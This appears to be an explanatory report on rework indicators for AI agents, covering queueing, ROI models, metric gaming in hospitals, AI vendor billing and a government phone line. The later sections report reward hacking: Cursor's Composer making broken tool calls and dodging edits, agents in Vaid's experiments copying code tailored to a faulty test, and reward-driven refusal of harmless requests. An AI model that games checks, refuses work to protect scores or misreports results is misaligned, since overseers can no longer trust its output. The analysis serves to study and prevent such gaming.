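The formulas are in Ferreira (2021), in *Computing Customers Sojourn Times in Jackson Networks Distribution Functions and Moments*. With $\lambda$ new issues an hour, a capacity of $\mu$ visits an hour and a return probability of $r$, the total number of visits is $\lambda/(1-r)$ an hour, and the mean time per visit is

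$$\frac{1}{\mu - \lambda/(1-r)}$$

In the last row, returns raise the workload by only 43%, but they use up nearly all of the spare time that keeps the employee's queue short. If a third of visits led to a return, the employee would get 15 visits an hour and the queue would grow without limit.

These numbers rest on several assumptions:

- New customers arrive at random at a steady average rate, and nobody leaves the queue.
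- The length of a visit follows an exponential distribution, with many short visits and a few long ones.
- Each visit has the same chance of leading to a return, however often the customer has been before, and return visits take as long as first ones on average.
- Returning customers join the back of the queue at once. A random delay before they return wouldn't change the average time per visit.
- The figures are long-run averages. At 95% busy, a queue that starts empty needs more than 100 hours of continuous work to approach them, so customers on a single eight-hour shift would usually wait less.

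Researchers have studied such queues for decades. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, trace them to a model by the mathematician Lajos Takács. Ding, Remerova and colleagues (2013), in *Fluid Approximation of a Call Center Model with Redials and Reconnects*, model both callers who hang up and try again and callers who return after speaking to someone, and warn that ignoring either group leads to the wrong number of staff. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) applies a similar model to call centres for American food benefits, where an average of 54.5% of callers gave up before reaching anyone. Many had to call again because they couldn't get benefits without an interview. Yom-Tov and Mandelbaum (2014), in *Erlang-R*, found that modelling returns matters most when demand changes over time, as it does during a normal working day.

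An AI agent can usually talk to many customers at once, so it may have no queue of its own. *Customer Service Operations* (Dada, Hathaway and Kagan, 2026) makes this assumption about chatbots. The queue forms for the people who handle the agent's failures. Suppose an agent handles 100 conversations an hour and passes its failures to an employee who already has 10 other issues an hour. If 3% of the agent's conversations fail, she gets 13 visits an hour and customers spend 30 minutes waiting and being served. If 4% fail, she gets 14 visits and customers spend an hour. The increase of one percentage point doubles customers' time but would barely show on the agent's dashboard.

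A failure therefore costs more when the team is busy. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models this by assigning each handover a fixed cost for the person's work plus a delay cost that grows with the queue.

Rework can also lengthen a queue even when AI reduces the average time per task, because a few long repairs delay every task behind them. In an example from Bartolucci and Vivo, a manual task takes about an hour. With AI, every task needs half an hour of review, and 15% later need a repair that averages 2.3 hours. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes. But if one task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait before work starts of 42 minutes with AI, compared with 33 minutes for manual work. AI shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, which is close to the manual team's limit.

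### What the formulas leave out

A bad agent looks cheaper when customers give up instead of going to a person. The $0.50 agent fails 40 times in 100. If 20 of those customers give up, only 20 reach a person, and the average cost falls from $3.70 to $2.10. That looks better than the $1 agent's $2.60, though the $0.50 agent has solved no more problems than before. Dividing the $210 spent on 100 customers by the 80 who got a solution gives $2.63, which is a fairer figure but still leaves out any business the company lost.

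If 1 task in 1,000 causes $5,000 of damage, these rare disasters add $5 to the average cost of a task, which is more than the whole cost of either agent. At that rate, a trial of 500 tasks has a 61% chance of containing no such disaster. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a company would need to check about 3,000 tasks and find none. It is more practical to estimate these losses separately, based on what the agent has permission to do, than to wait for them to appear in $p$.

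Some costs also appear long after the work is done, so a company should charge each repair to the month in which it accepted the faulty work, and revise the figures for earlier months as new costs come in.

### Showing a range

A company can only estimate $p$. Suppose it tests each agent on 100 tasks, and 60 of the fast agent's results last, compared with 90 of the careful agent's. The 95% interval for the fast agent's success rate is about 50% to 69%, which means 5.8 to 8.0 minutes per lasting result. The careful agent's interval is 83% to 94%, which means 5.3 to 6.1 minutes.

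The two ranges overlap slightly, but the company should look at the range for the difference. The careful agent saves 1.1 minutes, with a range from about 0 to 2.2. With 400 tasks per agent and the same success rates, that range would narrow to 0.6–1.7 minutes. This calculation treats the tasks as independent and the time per attempt as known, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The cost of a failure is often less certain than its probability. The company can make a small table with low, middle and high values for both to see whether the choice of agent changes. If the choice is the same throughout the table, the company can stop measuring.

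### Random assignment

The values of $p$ for two agents are comparable only if both agents receive the same mix of tasks. Random assignment is the cleanest way to arrange this:

1. Decide which tasks are safe for both agents, and exclude the rest.
2. When a task arrives, let a program pick the agent at random before anyone has read the task.
3. Count the task under that agent whatever happens next, including if the agent hands it on.
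4. Use the same observation window for both, and have someone check a sample of finished work without knowing which agent did it.
5. Record all the human time, including instructions, review and repair.

The second step prevents the problem that METR had when developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

A company that has already chosen an agent can keep a comparison group that the agent doesn't handle, like the random tenth of conversations sent to staff in the test of repeat contacts. If a new returns policy makes every customer angrier in June, the effect will appear in both groups, and the manager won't blame the agent.

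Good comparisons need more tasks than most pilots include. To reliably distinguish an agent whose results last 80% of the time from one at 85%, a company needs about 900 tasks per agent. Differences in time are also hard to detect. Lijo calculates that METR's 2025 trial, which had 246 tasks, could reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% effect would take about 1,350 tasks and proportionally more developers.

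Randomisation shows which agent is better on average, but not which is better for each task. Nobody in METR's data did the same task both with and without AI, so the share of tasks on which AI helped could be anywhere from 3% to 82%, according to Lijo. A company that wants different agents for different kinds of work should define those kinds before the trial and compare the agents within each.

The two groups can also affect each other. If both agents send their failures to the same employee, a rise in one agent's failures makes the other's customers wait longer. In software, one agent may have to build on code that the other wrote. Assigning each team or repository to a single agent reduces this problem but leaves far fewer independent units to compare.

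### DORA's return-on-investment model

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) asks a broader question, which is whether a company gets its money back from AI in the first year. The return on investment is the value minus the cost, divided by the cost. The sample company has 500 technical staff who each cost $176,000 a year:

| Item | How DORA calculates it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
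| Time saved | 12.5% of all staff time, about an hour a day | +$11.0 million |
| Extra features | 6 more a year, of which a third raise revenue of $100 million by 0.5% each | +$0.99 million |
| Downtime | 50 deployments with 5% failing become 56 with 6% failing; each failure lasts 4 hours at $100,000 an hour | −$0.34 million |
| Tools and training | Licences, usage, infrastructure and $9,600 of training per person | $5.07 million |
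| Learning period | 15% lower productivity for three months | $3.3 million |

The value comes to $11.6 million and the cost to $8.4 million, a return of 39%.

The rise in the change failure rate from 5% to 6% is an assumption, because the standard deviations in DORA's survey results don't convert into a failure rate. About $120,000 of the downtime loss would occur even if the rate stayed at 5%, because the company deploys more often.

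The failure rate has little effect on the return, which would fall to zero only if the rate reached about 21% with everything else unchanged. The time saved matters far more, because each percentage point of time saved is worth $880,000. If developers save 42 minutes a day instead of an hour, the return falls to zero. DORA cites estimates from 40 to 150 minutes a day, which give returns from −5% to +236% in the sample calculation.

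Most of the rework falls under one input in DORA's calculator, the *net* time saved. DORA tells users to subtract the extra checking before they enter this figure, but the calculator has no separate lines for review or repair, and it leaves out the deployment rework rate for simplicity. A user who enters the time developers feel they save, without subtracting the time a colleague spends reviewing and fixing the result, will overstate the return.

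The small downtime loss also depends on the sample company deploying about once a week. If it deployed ten times as often, with the same failure rates and cost per failure, the loss would be $3.4 million and the return would fall to 2%. Each failure might cost less at such a company, so this estimate also needs the company's own figures.

DORA presents the model as a high-uncertainty estimate to start a conversation, and it recommends testing several scenarios. With its example multipliers for a cautious scenario, 0.8 for value and 1.5 for costs, the 39% return becomes a 26% loss. With its optimistic multipliers, the return is 109%. DORA also acknowledges that including both the saved hours and the revenue from extra features may double-count some of the benefit. Without the feature revenue, the return is 27%.

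A company could make the model much more useful by replacing the 12.5% with its own measurements. It would randomly assign suitable tasks to be done with or without the agent, add up the authoring, review and repair time for each group, and divide each total by the number of changes that lasted. If the result was 100 minutes per lasting change without the agent and 92 with it, the net saving on those tasks would be 8%. Even if that saving applied to all the staff's work, the sample company would lose money in its first year.

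## How people and companies game rework indicators

When a company bases vendor payments or bonuses on lasting results, the people it judges have a reason to make more results look lasting. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops working well once someone makes it a target. In Harvey's example from software delivery, teams become more likely to game the metric if an executive announces that every application must deploy several times a day by the end of the year.

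Rework indicators are easy to game because they count records of rework, such as reopened tickets, rather than the hours spent on it. Suppose the web shop's service team resolves 200 tickets a week, 18 of them reopen, and the manager offers a bonus for a reopen rate below 5%. The team could earn the bonus by solving nine more customers' problems the first time. It could also earn it by answering nine of the returning customers in new tickets instead of reopening the old ones, which takes one click each and lowers the rate to 4.3% (9 of 209).

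### Seven ways to improve the number without reducing the rework

| What somebody does | Indicators that improve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relabels a failure | Change failure rate, deployment rework rate, revert rate | Engineers log an emergency fix as a planned release |
| Splits changes | Change failure rate, revert rate, follow-up-fix rate | A developer turns one invoice rewrite into five pull requests, so one fault affects 1 in 5 instead of 1 in 1 |
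| Opens a new ticket instead of the old one | Reopen rate | A clerk files a customer's second complaint as a new request |
| Closes tickets so that they can't reopen | Reopen rate | An administrator cuts the wait before closing from four days to one |
| Shortens the window | Repeat contact rate, revert rate, code survival | A report switches from 7-day to 2-day returns |
| Makes a person hard to reach | Escalation ratio, containment rate | The agent asks for an order number three times before it transfers anyone |
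| Refuses hard cases | Nearly all of them | The agent tells customers with customs problems to write a letter |

All of these can also happen for good reasons. Harvey recommends small changes, and a new question deserves a new ticket. Zendesk's *Closing stale tickets with the Tickets API* shows developers how to write a script that marks inactive tickets as solved and posts a comment saying so. This is routine, but if a ticket went stale because nobody answered it, the script records an unanswered request as resolved. If the shop adds 100 such tickets to its 200, and 4 customers object and reopen theirs, the reopen rate falls from 9% to 7.3% (22 of 300).

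A manager therefore only needs to check whether the hours of rework fell along with the indicator, and doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to cheat.

### Penalties for hospital readmissions

The best-documented parallel comes from American hospitals. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, pays less to hospitals whose patients are too often readmitted within 30 days of discharge. Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program in March 2010, and the penalties began in October 2012, initially for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. Medicare compares each hospital's readmissions with the number it would expect for patients of the same age, sex and health.

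Hospitals had a strong financial incentive to avoid readmission penalties. *Mandated report* (2018), by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, put the average penalty in 2018 at $217,000 and reported that 81% of hospitals were penalized. One excess readmission for heart failure cost a hospital almost five times as much as the original admission.

Between 2010 and 2016 the raw readmission rate fell by 3.0 percentage points for heart attacks, 2.2 for heart failure and 1.7 for pneumonia, compared with an average of 0.7 for conditions outside the programme. People disagree about how much of the fall came from better care.

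**Coding** explains part of it. In January 2011, Medicare introduced a new electronic claims format with room for 25 diagnoses instead of nine or ten. Two months earlier, 81% of admissions had listed nine or ten diagnoses, the old limit. That January, 70% listed eleven or more. Patients with longer lists look sicker, so the expected number of readmissions rises and the adjusted rate falls:

$$\text{adjusted rate} = \text{long-run average rate} \times \frac{\text{actual readmissions}}{\text{expected readmissions}}$$

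Suppose the long-run average is 22%, and 22 of every 100 patients return both before and after the change. If the longer lists raise the expected number from 22 to 23, the adjusted rate falls from 22% to 21%, even though the same number of patients returned.

Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019), in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare’s Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, recalculated readmission rates using only the first nine diagnoses on each claim. This reduced the apparent acceleration in the decline after the programme's announcement by 48%, from 1.04 to 0.54 percentage points a year. They attribute the difference to Medicare's change to the claim format, which they call a more mundane explanation than gaming. After also adjusting for differences in starting rates, they could not distinguish the decline for penalised conditions and hospitals from the decline for others.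 They conclude that the programme either had no effect or lowered readmissions everywhere by about half as much as earlier studies had estimated.

**Observation stays** explain a further part of the fall in readmissions. A patient "under observation" may lie in the same ward and see the same doctors as an admitted patient, but the stay counts neither as an original admission nor as a readmission. *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* (Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues, 2022) examined 8.9 million hospital stays. For the three penalised conditions, the ordinary readmission rate fell from 22.14% to 20.65%, a drop of 1.48 points before rounding. When the researchers counted observation stays both as original visits and as returns, the drop shrank to 0.66 points. They had already limited the diagnoses to nine per claim, so this difference is in addition to the coding effect.

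Hospitals also had reason to use observation because Medicare's auditors were refusing to pay for short admissions. One way to look for gaming is to compare patients who return just before day 30 with those who return just after, since only the earlier group can trigger a penalty. Albritton, Belnap and Savitz (2018), in *The Effect Of The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, did this for heart failure and found no effect across hospitals as a whole. But at hospitals that had not been penalized, observation was 5.4% more common just before the cutoff, so some of them may have avoided penalties by using it.

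MedPAC takes the more favourable view. It found that the increase in observation stays offset only a small share of the fall in readmissions, and that these stays grew at similar rates among patients with no recent admission. It concluded that hospitals had really changed their practice and that mortality had not risen as a result. It also concluded that the decline in readmissions was saving Medicare about $1.5 billion a year by 2016.

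Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, compared hospitals that the penalties affected to different degrees. Hospitals' responses to the penalties explained two-thirds of the fall in readmissions, and also a fall in deaths from heart attacks. But Gupta attributes only about half of the decrease in readmissions to better care, and the rest to hospitals becoming more selective about which returning patients they admitted, much like a service desk that refuses hard cases.

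These results conflict partly because the studies used different comparison groups. In Sabbatini and colleagues' full count, readmissions for conditions outside the programme fell by 0.76 points, slightly more than for the penalised ones. That suggests the penalties achieved nothing extra, unless hospitals responded by improving care for everyone, which would hide the benefit in this comparison. Gupta's design doesn't depend on that comparison, which is a good reason to believe some of the improvement was real. Still, anyone who judged the programme by its published rate would have overestimated it, and much of the error came from a change of form that wasn't meant as cheating.

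### Paying AI vendors per resolution

Several vendors of customer-service agents now charge for each resolution. The buyer pays nothing for most conversations that the agent fails to finish, which is an improvement on paying for every conversation. The difficulty is the customer who stops replying. Here is how three vendors treat that silence:

| | Intercom (Fin) | Zendesk | HubSpot |
|---|---|---|---|
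| Price per resolution | $0.99 | Depends on the contract | $0.50 |
| When silence counts | The agent's last message was an answer | A language model reads the conversation and judges that it solved the request | The agent shared a source or performed an action, and the customer didn't trigger a handoff |
| Length of the window | 24 hours after the last answer | 72 hours without a follow-up | 72 hours after the customer's last message |
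| If the customer returns later | Intercom deducts the charge, but only for a return to the same conversation | The tier definitions mention no deduction | The status stays the same, and a reply by email can lead to a second charge |

Intercom lists its terms on Fin's pricing page. Zendesk introduced its current tiers on 18 May 2026. HubSpot, a marketing and customer-service software company, gives its rules in *Understand the customer agent*, last updated in August 2026. It announced that the 50-cent price would take effect on 14 April.

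Suppose an agent emails a customer to say it has changed her address, but the change never saves. A week later she replies in the same thread. Intercom would deduct its 99-cent charge. HubSpot would keep its 50 cents, start a new 72-hour window and charge another 50 cents if the agent's second answer also counted as a resolution. If she phoned the company instead, Intercom's deduction wouldn't apply. Zendesk's rules before May 2026, set out in *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, treated one person's visits through different channels as separate interactions.

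Some of the detailed billing terms favour the vendor too. According to Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom counts and charges for a resolution even when a customer asks for a person, is asked for more information first and then stops replying. It also charges if an employee closes a conversation that Fin has answered but not escalated. HubSpot charges even if an employee notices that the agent is struggling and takes over, because only a handoff triggered by the customer prevents the charge.

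Buyers can easily misunderstand such rules. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's forum, bosbeest objected to counting silence as success but believed that Intercom had at least fixed the billing. Intercom replied that it had wrongly told customers at an event that a human reply after Fin's answer would prevent a charge.

Charging for conversations that customers leave silently gives a vendor an incentive to have its agent answer even when it is unsure. Suppose an agent on Intercom's terms answers in such a case, and 50% of customers get their problem solved, 30% leave quietly with the problem unsolved, and 20% ask for a person. The vendor earns 99 cents for each of the first two outcomes, an average of 79 cents per conversation, while handing the conversation over normally earns nothing. If only solved problems earned the fee, the average would be 50 cents. The vendor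 therefore gains about 30 cents per conversation from silent failures, and the buyer pays for any phone calls that follow. This example isn't evidence that a vendor has tuned its agent to exploit silence, and a vendor whose agent annoyed too many customers would lose contracts.

The vendors have built in some safeguards. Intercom doesn't charge if the customer ignores a clarifying question, and it lets buyers open each conversation they were charged for. It also charges for handoffs the buyer has built into a procedure, so Fin has no financial reason to avoid those. Zendesk charges nothing for "contained" conversations, which end quietly but fail the language model's check, and it shows buyers which tier each conversation received and why. Atlassian, another software company, plans to charge per resolution and already uses a language model to judge resolutions, according to its *About customer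 service agent resolutions*.

A check by a language model is better than a timer alone, but the model reads the conversation, so it would probably approve one in which the agent politely confirmed an address change that never saved. The vendor also runs the check, which determines how much the vendor is paid.

The dashboard may also use a looser definition of a resolution than the bill does. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains that the resolution rate used to include only verified resolutions and now also includes contained ones. If 550 of 1,000 conversations are verified resolutions and 150 are contained, the rate rises from 55% to 70% with no change in the agent. Zendesk warned customers that their rates might rise and recalculated up to two years of past data, so the trend on the dashboard should stay consistent. But a manager who compares the new rate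 with a report saved before the change will see a higher rate even if the agent hasn't improved.

Comparing vendors by their published rates is even harder. My AskAI's *What Is a Good AI Resolution Rate?* (2026) collected 195 figures from about 55 vendors and found a median of 72.5% for rates labelled "resolution" and 58.2% for those labelled "containment". Any one agent's containment rate should be higher than its resolution rate, so the reversal suggests that the labels mean little, or that companies with very different customers published the two kinds of figure. My AskAI, itself a vendor, says its resolution metric is strict, but it counts any conversation the AI handled without escalating to a person, which is closer to containment.

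### A telephone service that counted callbacks as no wait

Public services face the same temptation even when no fee is at stake. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) runs a national phone line for questions about pensions and benefits. *SSA’s Telephone Metrics*, a report by the agency's Office of the Inspector General, audited the line's figures for the 2025 fiscal year. According to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025), the agency had stopped publishing some figures that summer, including how long people waited for a callback.

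The agency emphasised its "average speed of answer", which had improved from 27.9 minutes to 15.9. According to the auditor, as reported in Briefly's digest of the Nextgov article, that figure counted callers who asked for a callback as having waited zero minutes, although callbacks took an average of an hour and 51 minutes to arrive. It also left out callers who hung up or heard a busy signal. People who stayed on the line waited 59 minutes on average.

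If everyone in the average either held or took a callback, about 27% must have held, because 27% of 59 minutes is 15.9. Counting the callers' actual waits would then give an average of about 97 minutes instead of 15.9. This estimate is rough because the published averages may not cover exactly the same calls.

The Social Security Administration's *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025) quotes the auditor's finding that the public metrics "were accurate". The auditor also found that service had improved and, according to Fox News, made no recommendations. The metric was accurate under the agency's definition, but it could still mislead anyone who took it for the time until a person answered. The audit's total of 68 million callers served is also easy to misread, because it includes callers helped only by an automated system.

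### Testing for gaming

The company in He and colleagues' study gave its developers a public target of doubling merged pull requests, so the researchers checked whether the rise reflected real work. Their four checks cover throughput, but a company can adapt them to rework:

| Check | What would suggest gaming | What He and colleagues found | What could still escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Output jumps for everyone soon after the announcement | Only about a 10% rise went with the target date; most of the gain followed each developer's use of AI | Gaming that begins when a developer gets the tool |
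| Size | Pull requests shrink | The median grew from 35 lines to 61 | AI that writes more lines for the same task |
| Type of work | Routine changes make up most of the increase | Features and bug fixes grew faster than maintenance | Misleading titles, because the researchers sorted changes partly by title |
| Hours | People simply work longer | Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain | Work that leaves no timestamp |

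The size check can miss splitting when an AI tool writes longer code. If a task used to take one pull request of 100 lines and the tool writes 240 lines for it, the developer can split them into two pull requests of 120. The count doubles and the average size rises, but the company gets the same feature. In the study, the number of files per pull request stayed the same, which makes simple splitting less likely. The researchers regard their checks as evidence against gaming but say the checks don't show what the added code was worth.

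For rework indicators, the timing check would mean looking for a sudden drop in the week a manager announces a bonus, before anyone could have improved the work. Another place to look is the end of the observation window, as in the heart-failure study. Suppose about 10 customers normally return on each of days 5 to 9. If the log suddenly shows 10, 10, 3, 17 and 10, somebody is probably holding day 7 complaints until the seven-day window has passed.

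To check the size of work items, a company can count tickets per customer or pull requests per task. These counts rise when people split work or open new tickets. To check the type of work, the company can track the share of hard cases and the share of fixes labelled as planned. All of these measures can also change for honest reasons, such as a new product or a busy season.

The hours check is the most useful of the four here. If the reopen rate halves but employees spend as long as before on returning customers, most of the improvement isn't real. The check needs a record of hours that employees have no reason to adjust. It also misses rework that the company has pushed onto customers, such as an hour spent trying to reach a human employee.

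### Making gaming harder

**Fixing definitions in advance**, as in the web shop's rules for merged code, stops people from choosing a flattering window or label later. When the company does need to change a definition, it can calculate both versions for a few months, as Ody and colleagues did when they limited the new claims to nine diagnoses. A fixed definition doesn't help if it was poor to begin with, and it gives people time to learn its gaps.

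**Paired indicators** work when gaming one makes the other worse. Harvey recommends several metrics with "a healthy amount of tension between them". MedPAC proposed a single hospital programme that would balance the incentives for lower readmissions and lower mortality. This pair is strong because a hospital that turns away patients who need treatment may see more of them die, and it can't relabel a death as an observation stay, as it could a readmission.

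Many pairs of indicators on service dashboards are weaker. My AskAI sensibly advises buyers to read the resolution rate alongside customer satisfaction and the reopen rate, but closing tickets early improves both rates, and customers who give up may not answer a satisfaction survey. The reopen rate pairs better with the repeat contact rate across all channels, which still counts customers who open a new ticket instead of reopening the old one. The escalation ratio pairs well with an estimate of missed escalations from a random sample. For software, the number of failures and the hours spent on repairs show whether a lower change failure rate comes only from more deployments.

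**Records kept by someone who isn't judged on them** are harder to manipulate. The finance team records refunds, the phone system logs calls that customers abandon, and on-call engineers can log incidents whether or not the delivery team calls them failures. But as the Social Security audit shows, an outside auditor can confirm every number and still leave a misleading definition in place.

**Random audits of closed work** check directly whether the work was resolved. Auditors can draw samples as they would to estimate missed escalations, and call the customer when the records are inconclusive. The sample should also include work that the indicator leaves out, such as abandoned conversations, refused cases and fixes relabelled as planned releases, because gaming moves failures into those categories.

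Even a small audit can deter persistent gaming, though it will probably miss a single false closure. If the company checks a random 2% of closed tickets, a clerk who falsely closes 50 in a month has a 64% chance of having at least one of them checked. A clerk who falsely closes only one has a 2% chance.

A buyer large enough to negotiate could have the vendor's bill reduced by the share of resolutions that an audit finds failed. If the buyer pays 99 cents for each of 7,000 resolutions a month, or $6,930, and 16 of a random 200 failed, an 8% reduction would save $554. Reading 200 conversations at three minutes each takes ten hours, so a monthly audit might barely pay for itself. Checking one sample a quarter and applying the result to all three months would cost a third as much, but the buyer would notice a sudden decline in quality later.

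The size of the reward or penalty also matters. In 2013 MedPAC suggested reducing each hospital's penalty to the cost of its excess readmissions, which would have cut the penalty for heart failure by about 70%. A company can likewise limit its bonus to the cost of the rework avoided. If a reopened ticket costs $8 in labour and each ticket that stays closed earns a $40 bonus, an employee who hides a reopening gains five times what the reopening costs the company.

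## How agents learn to game rework indicators

An AI agent trained on a rework indicator can learn to game it without planning to, whereas a clerk who files a complaint as a new ticket to protect a bonus does so knowingly. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, and a count of returning customers gives the same score whether a customer gave up or had the problem resolved.

### From an indicator to a training signal

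The usual method is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores for its behaviour. It turns an indicator into a training signal in three steps:

1. The company logs what the agent did and what followed, such as a customer's return or a developer undoing an edit.
2. A program converts each outcome into a score, the reward.
3. A training program changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that behaviour with above-average scores becomes more likely and the rest less likely.

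*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) describes one version of the third step, for a customer-support agent at T-Tech. The model generates eight replies to the same past message, and the program subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score. A reply that scores 0.7 becomes more likely if the group averages 0.5 and less likely if it averages 0.9. T-Tech's scores come mainly from checking facts, but the same calculation would work with scores based on customer returns.

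Intercom also plans to train Fin on outcomes. Fin's website describes a future version that "learns from every successful resolution". If those resolutions included every one Intercom bills for, some customers who left without replying would count as successes.

An agent can also pick up habits from scores without any change to its weights. In a test scenario from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a service agent has a memory of past satisfaction scores, in which refunds succeeded 99.5% of the time and explaining the policy succeeded 2% of the time. A customer then asks only what the exchange policy is, but the agent's memory favours a refund.

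### When a failed closure still pays

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for closing a ticket and loses $k$ points if the customer returns. It solves the problem with probability $p$, and if it fails, the customer returns with probability $r$. Customers with solved problems don't return. The expected score per closed ticket is

$$1 - k(1-p)r$$

With $k = 2$, $p = 0.1$ and $r = 0.2$, the average score is 0.64. Out of 100 tickets, the agent solves 10 and fails on 90, and 18 of those 90 customers return. The other 82 closures, 72 of which are failures, each score 1. That is above the average, so training strengthens the behaviour behind them.

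The agent could raise its average to 0.82 either by solving 55% of the problems instead of 10%, or by halving the share of unhappy customers who return, from 20% to 10%. If the observation window is seven days, it might achieve the second by telling customers that a change takes eight days to appear. The model would only have to produce such a reply by chance a few times for training to start reinforcing it.

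Now let the agent decline a ticket for a score of zero. Closing pays only if the expected score is positive, which means that the agent's chance of success must be above

$$1 - \frac{1}{kr}$$

If $kr$ is 1 or less, closing never has a negative expected score, however bad the agent is. Otherwise, training pushes the agent to decline any ticket below the threshold:

| Penalty for a return | 20% of unhappy customers return | 50% return | 80% return |
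|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Never declines | Never declines | Declines below 37.5% |
| 5 points | Never declines | Declines below 60% | Declines below 75% |
| 10 points | Declines below 50% | Declines below 80% | Declines below 87.5% |

An agent is often right to decline a hard case, since passing it to a person prevents a missed escalation. But its threshold for declining depends on how readily customers complain rather than on how much a failure hurts them. No single penalty suits both quiet and persistent customers. A 10-point penalty makes the agent reasonably careful with quiet customers, but it also makes the agent refuse persistent ones even when it has an 85% chance of solving their problem.

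Refusal appears in other kinds of training too. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that refused harmless or ambiguous requests because the rewards for refusing and answering were uneven. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

### Cursor's live training of Composer

In 2026 the code-editor company Cursor published *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, which describes how it trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of the developers who use it. Each cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from people's use of the current version, converts their reactions into rewards and updates all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

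The company tested the results on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit persists in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time for a response | −10.3% |

The first two are rework indicators, similar to code survival and repeat contacts. Elsewhere, Cursor defines a "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's proposed changes that are still in the code after fixed intervals. It also has a language model read users' replies to judge whether they are satisfied. Moving on to the next feature suggests that they are, while pasting in an error report suggests that they aren't.

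During training, Cursor's Composer model learned to avoid penalties by making broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally threw out any example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, so a broken call let it escape the penalty for failing the task. Cursor fixed this by counting the broken calls as bad outcomes.

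The other problem was harder to fix. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid losing points by not writing code. It began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and its editing rate would have fallen steeply without a correction. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised, but didn't publish the new formula. Cursor couldn't simply penalise questions, because a good agent should ask when a request is ambiguous.

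A different reward can instead discourage clarifying questions. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of chat models in live use, found that people often skipped the thumbs-up button after a clarifying question and pressed it after a final answer. A model trained to predict thumbs-up ratings therefore scored long answers above clarifying questions. The developers decided not to train directly on such signals and used them only as extra scores for ranking replies.

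### What Cursor's account can establish

Cursor had little to gain from inventing these two failures, and it explains how each followed from the reward, so its account is good evidence that live training can produce avoidance. But Cursor can report only the loopholes it found, so we can't tell from its account how many others remain.

The reported gains are much harder to assess. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and it doesn't say how long an edit had to last to count as persistent or whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points. If persistence and dissatisfied replies were also part of the reward, improvements in them show that training improved what it rewarded, but not that developers had less rework.

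The clarifying questions could raise the persistence figure. Suppose a model receives 80 easy requests and 20 hard ones, and 90% of its easy edits persist but only 40% of its hard ones. Then 80 of its 100 edits persist. If it replaces half of the hard edits with questions, 76 of 90 edits persist, or 84%. The figure rises by 4 points even though developers get 4 fewer lasting edits. Cursor's account doesn't establish that this happened in the A/B test. Reporting lasting edits per request as well would show whether it did.

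Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get something done. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward "truly captures what users want". That condition is hard to meet in a five-hour cycle. Users typically react to a suggested edit within an hour, but about half of the verified fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found within 30 days came after the first week.

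Waiting for those later failures would also make the training data out of date. Cursor prefers data from the same version of the model it is about to adjust. Training on an older version's behaviour increases the risk of reinforcing a habit too much, and the company could release more than 100 newer versions before a 30-day window closes.

Loopholes also keep appearing as models improve. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the next version began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments during its main training, which took place in simulated coding sessions. The team added rewards to correct such habits and ran separate tests for ambiguous requests and for questions that shouldn't lead to edits. The training tasks for the version after that included rebuilding features deleted from a code base. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once found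 a deleted function's signature in a leftover cache file. The company caught this with AI monitoring tools.

### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Agents can also copy bad behavior from each other's finished work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on six commercial models, which were not retrained during the experiments. The experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round.

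Each agent received a programming problem with several visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail that test. Agents had instructions not to tailor code to particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer.

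In most experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions, and a program labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. These results for one OpenAI model come from several experiments:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A team record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
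| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Catching the cheats helped, but it didn't stop other agents from copying them. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so it would have scored almost perfectly on a dashboard. Still, 59 of the 172 agents that next saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid's explanation is that an acceptance label works like permission. The record also shows agents a method that works, which would explain why many copied even rejected cheats.

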